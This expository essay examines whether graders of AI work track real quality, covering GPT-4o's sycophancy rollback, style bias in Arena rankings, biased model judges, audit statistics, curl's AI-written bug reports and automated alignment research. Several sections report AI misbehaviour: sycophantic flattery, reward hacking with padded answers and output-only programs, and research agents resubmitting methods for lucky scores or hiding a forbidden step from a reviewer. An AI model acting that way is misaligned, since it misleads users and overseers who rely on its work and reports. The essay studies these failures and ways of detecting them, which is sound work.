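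This fits the idea that approval teaches models to give in, but it doesn't show that approval is the cause. The further training usually begins by having models imitate example conversations, and the assistants in those examples may already be accommodating. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

Giving in to an objection is not always a fault either, since the user may be right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize researchers for measuring sycophancy in five different ways without asking how people perceive the answers. Readers may disagree about whether a reply is flattering or merely polite.

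### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The model had begun to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

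Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran automated tests, let a small number of users try it, and had experienced staff spend time with it in "vibe checks" that relied partly on taste. This time the automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

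OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between favourable metrics and an unease that testers could not fully explain, and it went with the metrics. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and had begun restoring the previous version by 28 April. It later called the release decision wrong and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when user tests look good. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the metrics overrule the testers' vibe checks.

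Here the testers' tacit standard did better than the proxies. The testers had an advantage over the thumbs-up button because nobody had trained the model to please them in particular. They also spent much longer with the model than a user who presses the button after one pleasant answer.

This is only one case, and we know about it because the testers turned out to be right. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates and most of those cause no trouble, their unease is a weak reason to stop a release. OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had raised concerns before. Their advantage might also shrink if the company began choosing updates by their approval, because training could then fit the model to their taste too.

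### Style in public rankings

Developers also compete for strangers' approval on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength score and predicts the chance that one will beat another from the difference between their scores.

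In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above several larger models on ChatBotArena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* noted the model's distinctive style of lists and line breaks. It also noted that Anthropic's rival model, Claude, refused slightly too many requests, and a voter who prefers an answer to a refusal isn't responding to formatting.

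To separate style from the rest, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the ranking formula: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS was the group that ran the Arena. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

σ(strength of A − strength of B + γz),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. With several features, each has its own γ and z.

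Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. For two equally strong models with otherwise similar answers, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise a model's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational. If longer answers are often better, the adjustment removes some credit for real quality as well as for padding. LMSYS said it planned to run randomised trials, which would avoid this problem.

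### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score that placed it second. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not from the model people could download. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers with many emoji. When the Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

The Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the first model to appeal to voters. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the thirty-place gap doesn't measure the effect of emoji. It does show that a company can tune a model for this grader and get a ranking that doesn't carry over to the product it releases.

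Companies could also test several unreleased versions on the Arena and publish only the best result. This raises the published score even if nobody learns anything about the voters. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the Arena's default rankings have been adjusted for style since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds, after LMArena noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Like a written rubric, each adjustment covers only what somebody has thought to include.

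### What French voters preferred

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. The votes covered 116 models, and the researchers measured each answer as it stood when the user voted.

In an analysis of formatting, length and language together, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 per cent higher odds of winning. An answer with a vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 17 per cent higher odds. These modest effects would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 per cent to about 53 and 54 per cent respectively.

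The formula includes each model's strength, so these figures don't simply reflect better models using more bold text. But the same model may use more bold text when it has more to say. A varied vocabulary is even harder to classify, because an answer that names particular places, tools or causes will use a wider range of words than a vague one.

The link with bold text was much weaker when users asked more than one question before voting. People who engage longer with an answer may rely less on how it looks. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do, or their questions, may differ in other ways.

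Small effects on single votes can move a model many places in a crowded ranking. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. The adjustment may remove as much useful information as bias, or the outside tests may measure abilities other than those that matter to voters. The researchers recommend publishing the two rankings side by side, so that someone choosing a model can at least see which models' positions depend heavily on presentation.

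## How to check whether a verdict on AI work still tracks quality

Zilinskas and colleagues could show which models' rankings depended on presentation, but not whether voters were wrong to care about it. More votes wouldn't have settled that. Somebody has to alter the answers and see whether the votes change, have an expert go through the answers slowly, or find out what happens when people use them. These checks usually take far more effort than a vote, so few graders can run them on every piece of work.

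### Matched pairs

The easiest check is to run the intervention test on the current grader, using pairs of answers that differ only in one marker, such as headings or a reference. A model judge can grade a few hundred pairs in an afternoon. Human graders take longer and may guess the test's purpose if they see both versions of an answer.

By 2024, researchers had listed many markers that might sway model judges. Those in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) include an answer's length, its emotional tone and whether it comes first or second. The paper credits earlier work by Chen, Stureborg and others with identifying *authority bias*, which favours answers that cite sources regardless of the sources' quality, and *beauty bias*, which favours attractive formatting.

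*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) has a careful design for testing authority bias. The researchers start with 150 pairs of answers, one better than the other. They add a book reference, a web address or a quotation to the worse answer, which gives 450 comparisons, then do the same to the better answer for another 450. If the worse answer starts to win, references can rescue poor work. The test also detects the opposite fault, a judge that distrusts references, because the better answer then starts to lose when they are added to it.

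Testing people and model judges on the same pairs shows whether they respond differently to the same marker. If people preferred the version with headings and bold type 55 per cent of the time and a model judge preferred it 85 per cent of the time, replacing the people with that judge would reward formatting much more.

A judge can also be accurate on ordinary work and still be easy to game. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore reports both how often judges were right about the original answers and how often altered versions swayed them. Even strong judges were highly susceptible to several of the twelve biases it tested. Those judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

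The marker that sways a grader can be outside the text, as an author label is. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models chose between literary passages written by people and by AI systems. People chose the AI passage 47.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5 per cent of the time when they were swapped. The models chose AI passages labelled as human 64.1 per cent of the time. Swapping the labels left the text unchanged, so a change in quality can't explain the shift.

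Editing the text is riskier, because even a harmless edit can change the verdict. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered only the spelling and punctuation of answers, then asked four model judges which of two options each answer supported. The changes could make the judges find bias in answers that had none. A tester should therefore make a third version of each answer, with an irrelevant edit of about the same size. If adding a reference improves the verdict on 12 per cent of answers, and the irrelevant edit does so on 7 per cent, the reference accounts for about 5 percentage points.

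Length is especially hard to test, because adding 200 words usually adds content or dilutes it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated answers at several levels of quality, but the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. People chose the better answer 66.9 per cent of the time, perhaps for its quality or perhaps for its length. The study then generated new versions of weaker answers, making them longer than the best ones, and 12 of the original judges made 300 fresh comparisons.

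Suppose people who guessed would pick the better answer 50 per cent of the time, L is the part of people's preference that goes with length, and Q is the rest, both in percentage points. When the better answer is longer, people choose it 50 + Q + L per cent of the time. After the reversal, when it is shorter, they choose it 50 + Q − L per cent of the time. If the two figures were 67 and 59, Q would be 13 and L would be 4. The researchers acknowledge that L would not be pure bias, because people may like longer answers for good reasons.

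Comparing only answers of equal length leaves other markers in place. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited people's preferences between AI-written descriptions of emotion. A rule that picked whichever system usually won, regardless of what the descriptions said, agreed with people on 66 per cent of pairs. On pairs of similar length, the rule did as well as judges trained on the data. When people had preferred the system that usually lost, the trained judges still picked the usual winner 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

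These judges had apparently learned to recognise a winning system by its style. A test on typical pairs would have missed this, for the same reason that the writer with four essays couldn't tell depth from polish. A developer should include many cases in which the usual signs of quality favour the worse response.

### Rechecking approved work

Matched pairs can reveal only the markers somebody has thought of, but a *slow audit* doesn't require knowing the markers in advance. The auditor draws a random sample of approved work, gives each piece a slow verdict, and counts how many should not have passed.

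Suppose the magazine's auditor rechecks 20 accepted essays and finds that 6 have no real insight. Her best estimate is that 30 per cent of acceptances are mistakes, but 20 essays leave a lot of uncertainty. The lower end of the usual 95 per cent interval is the failure rate p at which she would find six or more failures only 2.5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(20, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, adding up from k = 6 to 20,

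where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k essays out of 20. This gives p = 0.12. The upper end is the rate at which she would find six or fewer failures only 2.5 per cent of the time, which is 0.54. The table gives the same calculation for other audits.

| Failures found | Essays audited | Estimated false approvals | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 6 | 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
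| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% to 2% |
| 60 | 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

Auditing ten times as many essays makes the interval about a third as wide, but at four hours per slow verdict, it takes 800 hours instead of 80. The smaller audit is enough to reveal a problem, but a clean result from it shouldn't reassure the editor much.

Finding out whether verdicts are getting worse takes even more work. If false approvals rise from 10 to 20 per cent between one year and the next, the auditor needs about 200 essays from each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

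The sample has to be random because successfully gamed work attracts little attention. If the auditor rechecks only essays that readers complained about, she will find the clumsy failures but miss the essays that also fooled readers. If the editor chooses the sample, she will probably choose essays she is proud of. Drawing the sample after the editor has made her decisions also prevents writers from taking extra care over only the essays they expect someone to check.

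The auditor should be independent of the editor as well as slower. She shouldn't know the editor's comments on an essay, and ideally she shouldn't have learned her taste from the same back issues. Otherwise the same personal scene may impress her too, even after an afternoon with the essay. OpenAI's testers were similarly independent when they sensed a problem with GPT-4o.

Slow graders make mistakes too. Let f be the true share of false approvals, s the share of bad essays the auditor catches, and a the share of good essays she wrongly fails. The failure rate she reports will be

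q = sf + a(1 − f).

Suppose a checker looks at approved essays and fails 80 per cent of the bad ones (s = 0.8) and 10 per cent of the good ones (a = 0.1). If 5 per cent of the approvals are false, she will fail 13.5 per cent of the essays, and about 70 per cent of those will be good. She can estimate a by mixing in essays known to be good, and s by mixing in essays known to be bad. She can then calculate f, the share of approvals that are false, as (q − a)/(s − a), where q is the share of approved essays she fails. This only works if somebody can supply essays whose quality isn't in dispute.

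A developer might save money by using a language model as the auditor. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six models on 5,021 examples of honest work and reward hacking. The hacking included padded answers and programs that only output the expected results. The best models classified over 93 per cent of the examples correctly. On multi-step tasks with tools, however, the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate. Quan and colleagues note that those tasks differed from the rest in many other ways, so the number of steps may not be the reason.

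A detector's accuracy on a test set with many gamed answers overstates how useful its flags would be in practice, where gamed answers are rarer. One detector wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of honest work. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of gamed work, and a developer runs it on 1,000 answers, of which 20 are gamed. It will flag 18 gamed answers and about 22 honest ones, so it is useful for deciding which answers an expert should read but is a poor substitute for the expert.

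### When people try to use the work

A verdict is still an opinion even when the grader takes longer to reach it. An outcome check compares how good the work looked with what happened when somebody used it. Code suits this check because automated tests provide a quick verdict and real projects have stricter requirements.

One comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source software. A fix passes if the changed program passes a set of tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into their projects, reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the fixes had passed the tests.

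The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. This suggests that a, the share of good work that a slow grader rejects, is roughly 32 per cent. The researchers adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent approval would have an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

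Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Some fixes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem.

Whether wordy code is a substantive flaw depends on who will use it. A customer who wants a bug fixed may not care, but a maintainer has to work with the code for years. The comparison also gave each model only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a fix after a maintainer's comments. The newest model dated from autumn 2025, so current models may do better.

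A maintainer's approval is closer to actual use than a test result is, but it is still a verdict. To observe the outcome, a project would have to accept a random selection of fixes and count the faults they caused over the following year, which few would volunteer to do.

Research papers take even longer to prove useful. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a quicker way to check by asking people who had already spent months on the same question. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

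AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. They did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. The original authors then gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

One author objected that the agent had concluded that no such signal could work after a few had failed. The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

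Submitting the papers to a conference anonymously would have been a weaker check. NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

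The agents got many quick verdicts while they worked. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The AI reviews included many of the faults the human experts found, but listed them alongside minor ones, so the agents added caveats when they should have started again.

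A test of whether a grader tracks quality has to include some good work. The stricter AI reviews don't establish that the reviewers tracked quality because, as Kirgis and colleagues warn, both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

The authors weren't ideal graders either. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. In the experiment on literary passages, swapping labels changed people's choices by nearly 14 percentage points, and a bias of that size could cause a borderline paper to be rejected. These papers don't seem to have been borderline, but there were only two.

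### Asking contributors to back up their work

Slow verdicts take up a lot of the grader's time, so she may want contributors to share the burden. The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over the internet with perhaps 30 billion installations, has tried or considered many ways to do this. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that in 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, and that by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones.

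About a fifth of the reports the scheme received in 2025 were AI slop, and others were poor but not obviously AI-written. About 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine, down from roughly one in six in earlier years. Three or four volunteers and staff checked each report, usually spending between half an hour and three hours each. At those rates, the team would spend 9 to 72 person-hours checking reports for each genuine flaw when one report in six is genuine, and 30 to 240 when one in twenty is.

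Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a report from May 2025 that claimed a new attack on HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It included a demonstration, details of the set-up, and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function it named didn't exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, said he spent far too long on it. Details like these used to be good signs that a flaw was real, because they were hard to fake.

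That month Stenberg began asking everyone who sent a report whether they had used AI. In a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that those who had could expect "a stream of proof of actual intelligence follow-up questions". The question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI.

Follow-up questions can still expose someone who doesn't understand what he submitted. A person who really found a flaw can usually explain how he triggered it. But someone who doesn't understand his own report can paste written questions into a chatbot. Stenberg often got back an apology and a new explanation, and said it was like dealing with a proxy for a bot. A live conversation would make this harder, but it would take more of the grader's time. It would also test the contributor's understanding more than the report, and even a confused person can report a real flaw.

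Penalties also worked badly, though public shaming helped a little. HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects their report, and curl also banned people who sent slop. But anyone willing to start over could open a new account the following week.

Some people suggested a deposit that reporters would get back if the flaw was genuine. Let p be the chance that a report is genuine, B the reward, d the deposit and c the cost of the reporter's time. Sending the report pays if

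pB > (1 − p)d + c.

Curl paid $500 for a minor flaw. A careless reporter who spent almost no time and had a 5 per cent chance of success could expect about $25 per report, so a $27 deposit would make each report lose money on average. A careful researcher with a 50 per cent chance could still expect over $230, minus the value of her time. The deposit is therefore a useful signal in Spence's sense, because it costs careless reporters more on average than careful ones.

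Stenberg thought charging people would be hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to handle payments. A deposit also deters only people who know their chances are poor. Stenberg believed many reporters sincerely thought they were helping, and such people would have expected their money back.

Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. A few days later, Stenberg said early figures suggested that this might make little difference. But by April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the slop.

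Ending the payments may have helped, but the timing doesn't show that it did. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg gives better AI tools as the main reason and says maintainers of many other projects saw the same change. In the earlier model of a writer's effort, the tools had started to speed up work on substance as well as markers. If Stenberg is right, curl's reports improved mainly because genuine flaws had become easy to find.

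Many reports now include a *reproducer*, a program or set of steps that triggers the flaw. A maintainer can check the outcome of each submission by running its reproducer herself. She can't do this with pasted debugger output, because she has to take the reporter's word for it.

A reproducer shows that something goes wrong, but not that it matters. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. The team confirmed five. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong, since the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they classed bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The team still needed several days to check those classifications.

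### Research without an answer key

Curl's maintainers can run a program to see whether it fails. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, often has no such test. AI companies are starting to use AI systems for some of this research, and writers including John Wentworth and Joe Carlsmith have worried that wrong results will look right to the people who grade them.

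*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a version of this worry that applies even when the AI system is honest. Important parts of alignment research are fuzzy tasks, and people often can't tell whether these have been done well, so the research will contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. For researchers trying to make the next model safe, a convincing but mistaken method is worse than a failure they know about, because they may go ahead with the model believing it is safe.

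Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular error. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 400 times. But if their mistakes are systematic, for example because they share an assumption about how models learn, they will all miss it 30 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers won't help. AI reviewers trained in similar ways may well share such assumptions with one another and with the system whose work they review.

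A slow audit works only if someone could recognise the right answer after a week with the paper, and for some questions there may be no such person. Outcomes can also come too late. For example, we can't tell whether a method keeps a much more capable model honest until somebody has built that model and relied on it.

One partial answer, offered by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is to give AI agents research problems whose outcomes people can measure. Their work, done largely at Anthropic, covered ten known faults in language models, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models and received scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault.

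A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that scored 60 per cent on one benchmark, 50 per cent on another and zero on a third would have an ordinary average of 37 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

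For all ten faults, the best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They mostly reduced the faults in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, and worked on larger models. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the results didn't carry over. We would expect this if a single measure is easy to game and several different measures of the same fault are much harder to game.

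The agents' best methods also scored higher than the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed something. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would make the top score too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of the measurement error.

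Chen and colleagues also found agents trying to game the scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one of these reached the top three for its fault. Other agents built training data that resembled the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of this affected the methods in the main results. But the final check for cheating used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it was not very independent, and 2.4 per cent may be too low.

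Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that people can't easily check, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Measured outcomes make it reasonable to trust an AI researcher that reduces sycophancy on several tests it hasn't seen. They are much weaker evidence about an argument that some future model won't deceive anyone, because no benchmark measures that yet. The remaining dispute is over how much of the research needed for safety has outcomes that can be measured.

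One way to test graders is to take sound alignment papers, plant a serious error in half of them, and see how many of the errors reviewers catch. This is a matched-pair test in which the substance changes and the appearance stays the same. It would estimate s, the share of bad work that reviewers detect. The estimate would probably be too high, because an error that somebody knew how to plant is likely to be easier to find than one nobody has thought of.
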